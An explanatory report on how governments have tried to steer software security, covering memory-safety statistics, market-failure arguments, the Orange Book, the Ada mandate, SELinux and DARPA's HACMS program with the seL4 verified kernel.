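# Government efforts to steer software security technology, and what they imply for funding defensive AI

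## Why would a government try to steer software security?

Software security is the work of making programs resist attack. Companies do most of it because they write most software. Governments have an interest too, because armies, hospitals and power grids run on commercial code that no ministry could inspect or rewrite by itself. Some public effort goes into catching criminals and cleaning up after attacks. The rest goes into changing the technology so that programs contain fewer weaknesses to begin with. This is called steering, which means deliberate government action to change which technologies people develop or use.

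Governments have tried to steer software security in quite different ways. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for mathematically proven drone software through its HACMS program (from 2012). DARPA and later the British government funded CHERI (from 2010), a processor design that blocks common memory errors. Since 2022, US security agencies have urged developers to move away from older programming languages. Between 2023 and 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws.

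### A buffer overflow, step by step

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner never intended. The textbook example is the buffer overflow. Suppose a program in the language C keeps this record for each visitor:

```c
struct visitor {
    char name[8];
    int  is_admin;
};
```

The record normally takes up twelve consecutive bytes of memory. The first eight hold the name, and the next four hold a number that is 0 for ordinary visitors and nonzero for administrators. When a visitor types a name, the program copies it into the record with a standard C function, `strcpy`. This function copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of the text, without checking how much room there is for them.

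Now someone types nine letters, AAAAAAAAA. The first eight fill the space for the name, and the ninth goes into the next byte, which belongs to `is_admin`. The closing zero goes into the byte after that. On an ordinary PC or phone, `is_admin` now holds 65, the code for a capital A. The program then checks whether `is_admin` is nonzero. Because it is, the program opens the administrator's menu without requiring a password.

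Java, Python and Go prevent this with checks while the program runs, as *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) explains. C and C++ omit the checks for speed and close control of the hardware. A longer input can do more harm than changing one number, because it can overwrite the addresses that determine which instructions run next. The attacker may then run their own code, with what the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, describes as the same privilege as the system's owner. A related error, use after free, occurs when a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, when it may already hold an attacker's data.

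A program is memory-safe if it cannot read or write memory it is not allowed to use. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Go and Java, prevent most memory-access errors by design.

### What the 70% figure counts

The claim that about 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors appears in nearly every argument for public action. The figure comes from a 2019 conference talk by Matt Miller of Microsoft, which the company publicised in *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019). It covers only the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixes each year and enters in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws. A follow-up post by Microsoft (2019) added that the share had stayed at that level despite intense code review, training and automated analysis. Experienced engineers also make these errors. In the slides of a later talk, Miller (2020) included one that he had put into the Windows kernel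 himself.

Other companies' counts are close to Microsoft's. In *Memory safety*, Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, analysed 912 serious bugs since 2015 and also found that around 70% were memory-safety bugs, half of them use after free. Gaynor's *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security* collects more counts of memory-safety bugs: 173 of the 261 vulnerabilities that Apple fixed in iOS 12, 213 of 298 in one release of macOS, and 65% of those behind six months of updates to Ubuntu's Linux kernel. The agreement is hard to dismiss because different companies wrote this code in different decades, but all of these codebases are very large and written in C or C++.

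The figure therefore describes catalogued flaws in a particular kind of software, not break-ins. *C++ Safety, In Context* (Sutter, 2024) points out that many of the largest data breaches of 2023 had nothing to do with programming languages, and that companies report CVEs on themselves, choose which to report, and list flaws that nobody could exploit. Sutter chairs the C++ standards committee, so he has a stake in the debate, but his point holds. Officials often leave out the kind of software the figure covers. Jen Easterly, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), spoke in a CISA press release of "roughly 2/3 of software vulnerabilities" without mentioning programming languages, although the narrower version appeared a few lines earlier in the same release.

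A 2024 Google estimate, which *CHERI under Fault Injection* also cites, is a better guide to actual harm. In that estimate, memory errors account for 75% of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has a fix. The estimate still leaves out attacks that rely on stolen passwords or tricked employees.

### Ways to remove or contain flaws

One remedy is to rewrite a program in a memory-safe language. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically, with a machine-checked proof, that a program meets a written specification. For the visitor record, the specification might require that no name can change `is_admin`, and the proof would cover every possible name, including those nobody thought to test. But the proof covers only what is in the specification, and writing the proof takes a lot of expert labour.

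Compartmentalisation limits the damage from flaws that remain in software. Engineers divide the software into isolated parts so that an attacker who breaks into one cannot reach the others. Chrome, for example, isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. But each isolated process uses memory and power, and Chromium's engineers write that they are reaching the limits of the method.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find those that make it crash. A fuzzer would soon produce a name long enough to crash the visitor program, but it could easily miss the nine-letter name because that name doesn't cause a crash. A person still has to work out what went wrong in each crash, which is why Microsoft complains in its post of "haystacks of crashes to triage".

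Defensive AI is AI used to find, fix or prevent weaknesses in software, or to protect systems from attack. It overlaps with everything above, because an AI model can write a fuzzer's test code, propose a repair, translate C into Rust or draft a proof. *The Great Refactor*, a proposal by Bradley and Sastry from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the main bottleneck in software security is skilled labour. If so, cheap machine labour does more to make existing kinds of security work affordable than to make new kinds possible.

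### Why the market may supply too little

Many of these remedies are decades old, yet companies still sell software without them. The standard explanation is economic. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore compare software to the used-car market in a model by the economist George Akerlof. A town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers, similarly, can judge the price and the features but can't see a missing bounds check, and often the vendor can't either. A company that spent an extra year on safety would be charging for something its customers could not confirm, while a rival took the market. Anderson and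 Moore write that "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is rational under those conditions.

Much of the loss also falls on other people. When attackers took the credit records of 143 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, the breach harmed those people and other financial institutions. It also harmed the US government, because the records included those of employees with security clearances (Moore 2024, *Security Economics*). Equifax paid only part of the cost. Software vendors are in a similar position, since their customers spend large sums on installing patches and responding to incidents, as CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* notes. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) point out in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* that a vendor that skips safety saves money immediately, while the costs arrive later and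 are spread across many victims.

Open-source code is the hardest case. Anyone may use it for free, and its maintainers are often volunteers. Bradley and Sastry give several well-known examples. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, had five core developers in 2014, when the Heartbleed flaw exposed at least half a million servers and led to clean-up costs estimated at $500 million or more. Dnsmasq, a networking tool in most versions of Linux and many home routers, had one main maintainer when researchers disclosed a set of buffer overflows in 2017. Every company that ships such code benefits from a fix no matter who pays for it, so each has a reason to let others pay.

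With secure hardware, chip makers and software makers also wait for each other to act. *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a market study for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes how chip makers will not produce a secure processor for which no software exists, since nobody would buy it, and software makers will not write for a processor that does not exist. Consumers, mostly unaware of the risk, ask neither to start. Anderson and Moore make the general point that a technology whose value depends on how many others use it can stall permanently if everyone waits. Some security tools avoided this problem, such as SSH, which encrypts connections between computers. It was useful inside the first firm that installed it, so firms could adopt it one at a time. The first buyer of a new kind of processor benefits far less, so the case for public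 money is clearest for a first chip and the software to run on it.

*Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, disputes this diagnosis, calling it a "colossal error" to infer a market failure merely because some costs fall on outsiders. The logic holds when a firm would fix a flaw for its own sake. The firm will then fix it whether or not others benefit, so a government has nothing to correct.

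Large firms do have such reasons. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, after Google had spent years writing a growing share of its new code in memory-safe languages. Rust code also spent about 25% less time in review than C++ code, and engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google reported these figures about its own project, though they compare similar changes by largely overlapping groups of developers. Watson and colleagues list more examples, including bounds checks that Google added to its existing C++ code, which slowed the code by under 1%. Their concession is somewhat more credible because several of them helped design CHERI and one of their employers, SCI Semiconductor, has a commercial interest in it.

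These cases differ from dnsmasq in ownership. Google writes Android's code, pays the engineers who patch it and suffers when users lose trust. The argument for public intervention is weak when one company has all three roles. It is much stronger for shared code with a single maintainer, and for chips that no company will build first.

### What a government can do about it

Moore observes that governments lack the budget to fund the private sector's security and seldom control the systems at risk. They therefore have to look for leverage, which they can get in six main ways.

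| Means | What it can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research contract | Whether a technology exists, and whether anyone has evidence that it works | DARPA's HACMS program, from 2012 |
| Prototype | Whether outsiders can try the technology before there is a market for it | Britain's Digital Security by Design programme for CHERI, 2019 to 2025 |
| Prize | Who works on a problem, including teams that would never bid for a contract | AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025 |
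| Advice | What managers and buyers know, and what they ask suppliers | US guidance on memory-safe languages, from 2022 |
| Purchasing rule | What suppliers must offer to win the government's custom | A memory-safety requirement in procurement, which DSIT's study recommends |
| Law | Who pays when a product fails, across a whole market | US rules that make banks liable for card fraud |

Contracts, prototypes and prizes add to the supply of technology but do little for a vendor whose customers will not pay for safety. Purchasing rules and law affect demand, but unlike the first three, they need a way to specify what is required. Watson and colleagues argue that no shared, technology-neutral vocabulary for memory safety exists, so a ministry that wanted to buy "memory-safe" equipment would struggle to write the contract or check what was delivered. Advice is the cheapest option, but it doesn't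 change anyone's costs.

Banking shows how much liability might matter. American banks generally had to refund disputed card payments, while British banks could often blame the customer. Anderson and Moore report that the British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, because their staff knew that complaints would not be taken seriously and grew careless. Two countries are a small sample, however. The Mercatus Center's main worry about regulation is that a bad rule can do damage across an entire market.

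### How to judge whether steering worked

It helps to separate four stages of adoption, because a successful demonstration is easy to mistake for wider success. A technology is *demonstrated* when its developers have shown that it works in a test. It is *piloted* when an outside organisation runs a limited trial on its own systems. It has *shipped in products* when customers can buy or download a product that contains it. It is *usual practice* when engineers in a field use it unless they have a reason not to. A technology can be at different stages in different fields. For example, languages like Java have been usual practice in business software for decades, while operating-system kernels are still mostly written in C.

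How much credit a government deserves for a technology depends on what would have happened without its action, not on the stage the technology has reached. According to CISA, an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, began work on Rust in 2006, and version 1.0 followed in 2015. Microsoft was publicly making the case for Rust by 2019, three years before the NSA's first guidance on memory safety, so at least some of its later growth would have come anyway. A government has a stronger claim to credit for a chip that no company would have paid to build, even if it sells poorly. Often the government's effect will be on timing, because public money can bring forward by some years a change that was already on its way. The useful evidence is who paid for the first working version, whether later adopters built on it, and what the firms concerned were already doing before the government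 acted.

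## What did purchasing rules and public code achieve before 2010?

Long before HACMS or CHERI, the US government made three attempts to steer software security that are now old enough to judge by their results. In 1983 the Defense Department published the Orange Book, a set of grades for the security of commercial computer systems. That year it also told contractors to write new mission-critical software in the programming language Ada. In 2000 the NSA gave away the code for a more secure version of Linux. The two purchasing rules mostly failed to change what the industry built, while the NSA's code became part of Linux and, much later, of Android phones.

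### The Orange Book and its grades

In the 1960s computers began to serve many people at once, and the armed forces wanted users with different security clearances to share a machine. An expert panel told the Air Force in 1972 that hired attackers had broken into every system they had tried. The panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost $100 million a year. It proposed a "security kernel", a core of the operating system that would check every access to data and be small enough to analyze completely.

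For most of the 1970s the military paid researchers and contractors to build such systems. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes the approach that replaced this. The government would publish criteria, companies would build products to meet them, and experts at a new centre inside the NSA would grade the results. The centre's staff expected vendors to start with the easy grades and aim for higher ones as customers learned to ask for more. Lipner writes as a participant who reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later cancelled the best-known product designed for its top grade.

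The final version, issued in 1985, had seven classes. The counts below are Lipner's and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | What a product needed | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; this was the grade for minimal protection | – |
| C1 | Users can control who else may use their files | 1 |
| C2 | Also a log of security events, and no remnants of deleted files in new ones | 32 |
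| B1 | Also labels such as "secret" on data, with access rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | Also a formal written model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | Also a convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Also a proof, made with approved software tools, that the specification fits the model | 4 |

Systems rated B1 or higher prevented a user cleared for "secret" from opening a "top secret" file. They also prevented a program working with secret data from writing it into a file that less-cleared people could read. Without the second rule, a malicious program could leak anything its user was allowed to see.

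Even at A1, the proof covered only the design. Drafts had included a higher class, A2, with proofs down to the source code, but the technology was not ready. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) cites an estimate from one early project that a trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and that fewer than 200 such specialists existed. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem-proving software, called proofs of design alone a "travesty of mathematical proof" because the code might not follow the design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that proofs of code were worthless if the specification was wrong, and that checking the design first would therefore bring benefits sooner.

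### Why evaluation was slow

The people who wrote the Orange Book had worked together for years and knew what they meant by its terms. Most evaluators had not been part of that group, and they had to apply the text to products its writers had never seen. Class C2 required access controls on "named objects", and evaluators and vendors argued over whether these included a channel through which two programs exchange messages. They also argued over whether an operator who could already walk up to the machine and pull out a disk had to log in. The online forum for such questions gathered more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. In 1988 one evaluator defined "security relevant" as anything "the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

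Paperwork added to the delay. The book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on it because they could not understand the products without it. Vendors hired people to write documents that their own developers never used. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received the highest rating, A1, in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

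### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment, then a leading maker of minicomputers, began planning an A1 system for its VAX machines in 1981. It had a research prototype running by 1984, and outside customers began full tests in late 1989. Digital cancelled the project in 1990, although the team was confident of an A1 rating.

Lipner, the responsible manager, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that too few customers would have bought the system. Export controls on B3 and A1 systems would probably have blocked many sales, even to NATO allies. The VAX model it ran on was by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, and prospective customers complained. Above all, the system was for sharing one large computer, and customers were moving to workstations. Digital had plans to fix these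 problems but did not expect sales to repay the cost.

Sales of Honeywell's SCOMP, which in 1985 became the first system to reach A1, suggest that Lipner was right that there were too few buyers, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so the company dropped the formal proofs.

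The government's own buyers made this worse. Agencies asked for strong security in calls for bids and then waived the requirement because secure products were expensive and years behind ordinary ones. Low sales kept prices high, which drove away more buyers.

### What the lower grades achieved

In 1987 a new policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most large vendors responded by submitting their standard operating systems for evaluation. Completed evaluations across all classes rose from two or three a year in the mid-1980s to a peak of 17 in 1994. The features that C2 required are common today, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

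Whether the grades made anyone safer is much less clear. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products were no harder to attack than others. In 2014 the US body that had inherited the scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. Few people outside the military used the labels required from B1 upwards, and in a Navy experiment an email system built around them was almost unusable. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good because it drew researchers and vendors into work that customers did not want.

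### The Ada mandate

The Defense Department wanted a common programming language mainly to save money. Its programmers used at least 450 languages and dialects in the 1970s, according to a widely cited estimate in the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), and often only the original contractor could maintain a system. The department commissioned a single replacement, Ada, and released it in 1980. Ada also helps with security because, like Java, it checks array bounds while a program runs.

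In 1983 the department required Ada for all new mission-critical software, such as the programs that run weapons. Most such systems still used other languages, partly because the tools for Ada were immature. In 1987 the department extended the rule to most of the software it commissioned or wrote itself. Off-the-shelf commercial products were exempt. Any other project that wanted a different language needed a waiver. To get one, it had to choose a language from an approved list and show that this choice would cost less over the software's life.

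Few projects asked for a waiver from the Ada rule. The council's committee counted 31 waivers between 1992 and its report, although in 1994 Ada accounted for only 33% of mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages. C, which was never on the approved list, accounted for 22%. Some of that code was older than the rule, but the committee also heard testimony that many projects had ignored it. No Pentagon official had cracked down on them, according to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996). Other managers used Ada where it made little sense because they feared that requesting a waiver would reflect badly on them.

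In an online discussion started by Harbaugh (1997), *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)*, Robert Dewar, whose company sold Ada compilers, said a director of a large defence project had asked him for a tool to translate Ada into C++. He said the director's engineers preferred Ada, but the general in charge insisted on C++.

Commercial developers had little reason to switch to Ada. Reliable compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run, took several years to appear for Ada, and the early ones were slow and expensive. C compilers were easier to write, so a new processor usually got one first and an Ada compiler last. In 1996, only 6 of the 53 leading American computer science departments offered a course in Ada. In job advertisements in two big newspapers, Ada made up under 3% of the mentions of languages and tools, while C and C++ each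 made up more than 23%. Programmers who might want to leave the defence industry had good reason to learn another language. The commercial software market had also grown so fast that the department was no longer a dominant customer, though it was still a large one.

The committee still thought that Ada gave the military better weapons software at a lower lifetime cost. It admitted that the data were too thin to prove this without expert judgement, and two members' firms sold Ada products. It recommended keeping the rule for weapons and similar systems and dropping it elsewhere. It also told the department to spend about $15 million a year on tools and training or abandon the rule, because the market alone would not sustain Ada. The department was then planning to cut its support from $10 million a year to almost nothing.

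Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, went further than the committee and ended the Ada requirement for all software, including weapons software, on 29 April 1997 (Paige, *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, 1997). "Ada will compete better without the mandate", he said (quoted in Kempe, 1997). The department then announced that it would close the Ada Joint Program Office, which promoted the language and cost about $4 million a year (Route Fifty, *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office*, 1998).

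Ada stayed in use after the rule ended. The military had about 50 million lines of it in weapons and command systems, and no quick or cheap way to translate them. Outside defence, the council found Ada mostly in fields with similar needs, such as commercial aviation, process control and medical instruments, and did not expect much growth beyond them.

### SELinux

By 2000, agencies that needed security labels on their data relied on special editions of Unix that a few vendors still maintained, such as Trusted Solaris. After a DARPA workshop that year, the Linux developer Ted Ts'o (writing as tytso in *NSA Releases High Security Version Of Linux*) said officials feared that the vendors would drop these editions. Officials wanted a system whose source code they could keep.

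These editions added mandatory access control, which the Orange Book had required at B1 and above. On an ordinary system, the owner of a file decides who may use it, and a program has all the rights of the person who runs it. An attacker who takes over a program with administrator's rights therefore controls the machine. Under mandatory access control, the operating system also checks every action against a central policy that users and programs cannot override.

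Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) assigns each running program to a "domain" and each file a "type". Its policy lists what each domain may do with each type and forbids everything else. Suppose an attacker uses a buffer overflow to take over a web server. If the policy lets the server's domain only read web pages and write to its own log, the attacker can do those things but cannot open the password file, even if the server runs with administrator rights.

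NSA researchers had worked on the design through the 1990s with a contractor, Secure Computing Corporation, according to O'Reilly's *SELinux History*. They first tried it on Mach and Fluke, two university research operating systems, and released a version for Linux on 22 December 2000. Loscocco (2000), in *Security-enhanced Linux available at NSA site*, told Linux developers that his team had picked Linux because it was growing quickly and open to outside contributions. He acknowledged that the code ran on only one family of processors and that nobody had yet tuned it for speed. He offered it as a starting point for discussion and hoped it would be included in a later series of the Linux kernel.

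The NSA released the code under the same licence as Linux, so anyone could change it and pass it on. In 2001 the agency added $1.2 million for two more years of development, according to *NSA to Fund Secure Linux* (Dyck, 2001). Linux adopted the underlying design, and developers ported it to Solaris, FreeBSD and Darwin, the core of Apple's operating systems. The $1.2 million was a small sum for these results, though it excludes the decade of research that came before.

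The first Android release to enforce SELinux was version 4.4, which Smalley (2014) dates to 31 October 2013, almost thirteen years after the NSA published the SELinux code. Enforcement matters because SELinux can also run in a "permissive" mode, which records forbidden actions but doesn't block them. The rules for Android 8.1, in the Android Open Source Project's *Kernel Security Features*, require manufacturers to enforce SELinux in every domain on devices that run Linux and to keep the core prohibitions in the standard policy. Devices with another kernel need an equivalent system.

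### Was the government too small a buyer?

Lipner blames the Orange Book's failure on the small size of the government market, and the council gives a similar reason for Ada's failure to spread. That explanation fits the A1 systems well, since they took years of effort and had a few dozen buyers. But the government was just as small a buyer of C2 systems, and vendors complied with C2, which required features close to what their products already had. Apparently a small customer can get vendors to make small changes, particularly if they can make a change once and sell the result to everyone.

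Market size explains less about Ada's limited use in weapons software. The Defense Department was the main customer and could have refused to pay for code in other languages. Ada became the most common language in weapons software, but two-thirds of the code was in other languages because the department did not enforce its rule requiring Ada. Project managers were responsible for budgets and deadlines, while Ada's savings from easier maintenance would come years later, often under a different manager.

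A technology's fit with what developers already used seems to have mattered at least as much. The NSA's design ran first on Mach and Fluke, but it reached ordinary users only through Linux and later systems. Because SELinux was added to an existing system, most programs didn't have to change. Ada required new code and retrained staff, and an A1 system required a new operating system.

Free code alone was not enough to bring wide adoption. By 1997 Ada also had a good free compiler, but the council still expected little growth in its use because most organisations had already invested in other languages.

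Other differences between the cases make it hard to say how much fit contributed. The Orange Book's labels were designed for military secrets, whereas an administrator could adapt SELinux's policy to a web server or a phone, so SELinux may have spread because it was a better design. It also arrived when far more computers were connected to the internet. And SELinux is a famous success, while few people write histories of government code that nobody adopted, so this one case is weak evidence of how often such releases succeed.

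The NSA has a good claim to some credit, since it paid for the first working version of SELinux and Android built on it directly. But Google might have found another way to confine programs by 2013, and its rules accept an equivalent to SELinux. The number of devices running SELinux also doesn't show how many attacks it has stopped.

SELinux eventually reached every new Android phone through a private mandate. Google made enforcement compulsory in every domain after several Android releases had shipped with SELinux, and it gave manufacturers a working policy to start from. The Defense Department, by contrast, required Ada in 1983, before contractors had a reliable compiler.

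## What did HACMS prove, and who uses verified software now?

Unlike the Ada mandate, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which began in 2012, started with the technology. The agency paid researchers to build vehicle software that could withstand attack, and the program's managers hoped that military buyers would then ask for it. Hired attackers easily hijacked a small drone and a helicopter before researchers rebuilt the software. Afterward the attackers failed, even though they had all the source code. Military buyers have been slow to adopt the results. In May 2026, nine years after the program's best-known flight, the Pentagon was still working out a strategy for using them.

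### Vehicles and teams

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who all managed HACMS, write in *The HACMS program* (2017) that academics had found four ways to replace the software in a car without touching the car. One used a song that played normally on a PC but caused a buffer overflow in the car's CD player. An attacker could reach the brakes from the CD player because every computer in the car could send messages to every other.

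Kathleen Fisher presented the program to bidders in February 2012 (DARPA, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, 2012). It was meant to produce a set of public tools for both commercial and defence software (Infosecurity Magazine, *DARPA seeks to beef up embedded computer system security*). DARPA's case study, *HACMS*, gives no budget, which makes it hard to judge value for money.

Researchers worked on pairs of vehicles, one open and one restricted. They developed each method on the open vehicle, which anyone in the program could study, and engineers with access to the restricted vehicle then applied it there. For aircraft, the open vehicle was a hobbyist's quadcopter and the restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota made tools for analysing designs, the software company Galois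 made programming languages, and the Australian laboratory Data61 supplied the operating system. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter.

The program ran in three 18-month phases, each ending with a red-team test. DARPA assumed that attackers would know everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but would not have physical access to it. The program's managers cared most about remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many vehicles at once.

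### What the seL4 proof covers

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has complete control of the machine, so an attacker who takes it over can reach every program. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only the few jobs that need this control, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs, which keeps the kernel to about 10,000 lines of C.

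Data61's predecessor, NICTA, completed the first proof of seL4 in 2009. Fisher and colleagues write that seL4 and CompCert, a verified C compiler from the French institute INRIA, were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. DARPA was therefore building on technology that others had already shown to work.

The main theorem about seL4, called functional correctness, is that the kernel's C code can behave only in ways that its specification allows. The researchers wrote the specification, which describes what each kernel operation may do, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step of their proof. Since the specification allows no buffer overflows or uses of memory after it has been released, the kernel has none either, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

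The specification also made it easier to prove security properties. A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory or a message channel only if it holds a "capability", a kind of key that names the object and lists the permitted actions. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, explains two theorems about these keys: no program can gain more authority than the system's access policy predicts, and no program can change data unless the policy allows it. A further proof shows that a program cannot learn another's secrets without permission, a property called confidentiality.

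The 2009 proof stopped at the C code. The seL4 Foundation explains that later work extended it to the binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

### What the proof assumes

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind these theorems. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code are correct, along with some 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also assumes that the hardware works as its manual describes. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, and the proof assumes that they don't overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

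The C compiler CompCert shows that a proof can achieve a lot even when one of its assumptions fails. In 2011 a team led by John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, in parts outside its proof or in its description of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the team had found no bugs in the verified middle part of CompCert, though it found bugs in the same part of every other compiler it tested.

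### What the proof cost

Fisher and colleagues report that building seL4 took two person-years and proving it correct took another 11. The team spent nine more person-years on tools. The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C, so the proof covered roughly 800 lines per person-year, or between three and four per working day. The estimate from the Orange Book era was two to six lines a day, so specialists had apparently not become much faster. But they had chosen a program that was small enough to finish and useful in many products, and they had proved the code as well as the design.

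Other projects cost less. Fisher and colleagues collected these figures in 2017:

| Verified system | Size in lines | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for a comparable unverified kernel |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 of code and proof | 3 | Its programs run 7% slower than those from the common compiler GCC at a low optimisation setting |
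| FSCQ file system | 24,000 of code and proof | Under 5 | 80% of the speed of a simple unverified file system |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 of code and proof | 0.5 | 24% slower than the unverified engine it uses |

Trustworthy Systems, the seL4 team's research group, puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, including documentation and research, and thinks it could repeat the work in under 10. It compares this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high grade of conventional security certification, or $8.7 million for seL4. The comparison favours proof, but it matters only to a buyer who would otherwise have paid for such a certificate, and most software companies pay for neither proof nor certification.

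### Securing the rest of the vehicle

Even with a perfect kernel, a faulty program that has permission to steer a drone can crash it. The HACMS teams therefore also had to deal with the software above the kernel, and they did so mostly with methods that took less work than full proof.

Galois designed a programming language, Ivory, whose compiler produces C code. Ivory fixes the length of every array and forbids arithmetic on memory addresses, among other restrictions, so a programmer could not use it to write code with the visitor-record overflow. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team rewrote all of the quadcopter's flight-control functions in Ivory. Boeing's engineers used Ivory for critical control and communication functions on the helicopter.

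HACMS researchers verified parsers, the code that turns incoming data, such as a radio message, into a form the program can use. Parsers handle whatever an attacker sends, and DARPA blames faulty ones for a significant share of successful attacks. The researchers verified that their parsers would behave as intended on every possible input. They also proved that the quadcopter as a whole drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.

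Engineers next checked the design. They described each vehicle in a modelling language that records every component and every connection between them. For each component they wrote a contract, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. A tool called AGREE then checked whether these guarantees together implied the one wanted for the whole vehicle. On the helicopter, for example, engineers used AGREE to verify the rules that let some ground stations only point the camera and others set the course. Another tool generated the operating system's configuration from the model, so the finished software had the same connections as the design they had analysed.

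Finally, the teams isolated the software that was impractical to rewrite. Each aircraft had a flight computer that kept it in the air and a mission computer that communicated with the ground. On the mission computer, seL4 ran ordinary Linux and the camera software inside a sealed partition. On the quadcopter, radio messages went to a separate component that held the encryption keys, and only this component could pass commands to the flight computer. An attacker who took over Linux could send false pictures to the ground but had no capability for the flight controls.

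Boeing converted the helicopter's software in stages because the helicopter could not be grounded for years during a full rewrite. Its engineers first put the existing mission software, 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, into one partition on top of seL4. The seL4 developers note that this step added no security by itself, but it let the engineers split the software into several partitions and then replace the most critical ones with new code.

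DARPA says the quadcopter team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines "with formal methods", but not all of those lines have a proof like seL4's. Ivory guarantees that code is memory-safe but not that it behaves correctly, and seL4's developers say they had no overall proof of the system's security. The helicopter's flight computer also kept running VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof like seL4's. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

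### Six weeks to break in

DARPA hired professional penetration testers as its red team. At the start of the program, they had six weeks with the original vehicles, documentation and source code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves. They broke into the helicopter in less than an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in other companies' components, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

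After the first phase, the red team had another six weeks to attack the rebuilt quadcopter by radio, with the same documents and code, but they did not get in. In the second phase they attacked both aircraft. DARPA also gave them administrator rights inside the Linux partition, where they could run any code, to simulate a successful attack on the camera software. In one test, they launched a full attack from inside the partition during a flight. They destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

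HACMS became famous for a flight in February 2017 at a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona. The Little Bird flew itself around nearby hills while under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick, which simulated an attack introduced by a careless or disloyal mechanic. The attacks damaged some subsystems but did not affect the flight. DARPA stresses that it was confident enough to risk the lives of two pilots, but the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous functions at any time. The flight also tested prepared attacks rather than being another open-ended search for weaknesses.

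In 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker convention, and invited people to take control of it. Nobody succeeded, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*. This adds a little to the evidence from the earlier tests because the attackers were outsiders, but the test in which the red team had access to the Linux partition was much harder.

DARPA writes that nobody has hacked the system "to this day". That is strong evidence of its security, particularly because the same testers had broken into the old versions, but it does not prove the aircraft cannot be hacked. The red team's final report more cautiously called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". The design could not prevent radio jamming, and the vehicles had to accept commands from anyone who stole an authorised operator's identity. The tests did not cover attacks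 on the hardware, and they lasted six weeks, whereas a foreign intelligence service could spend years on a target.

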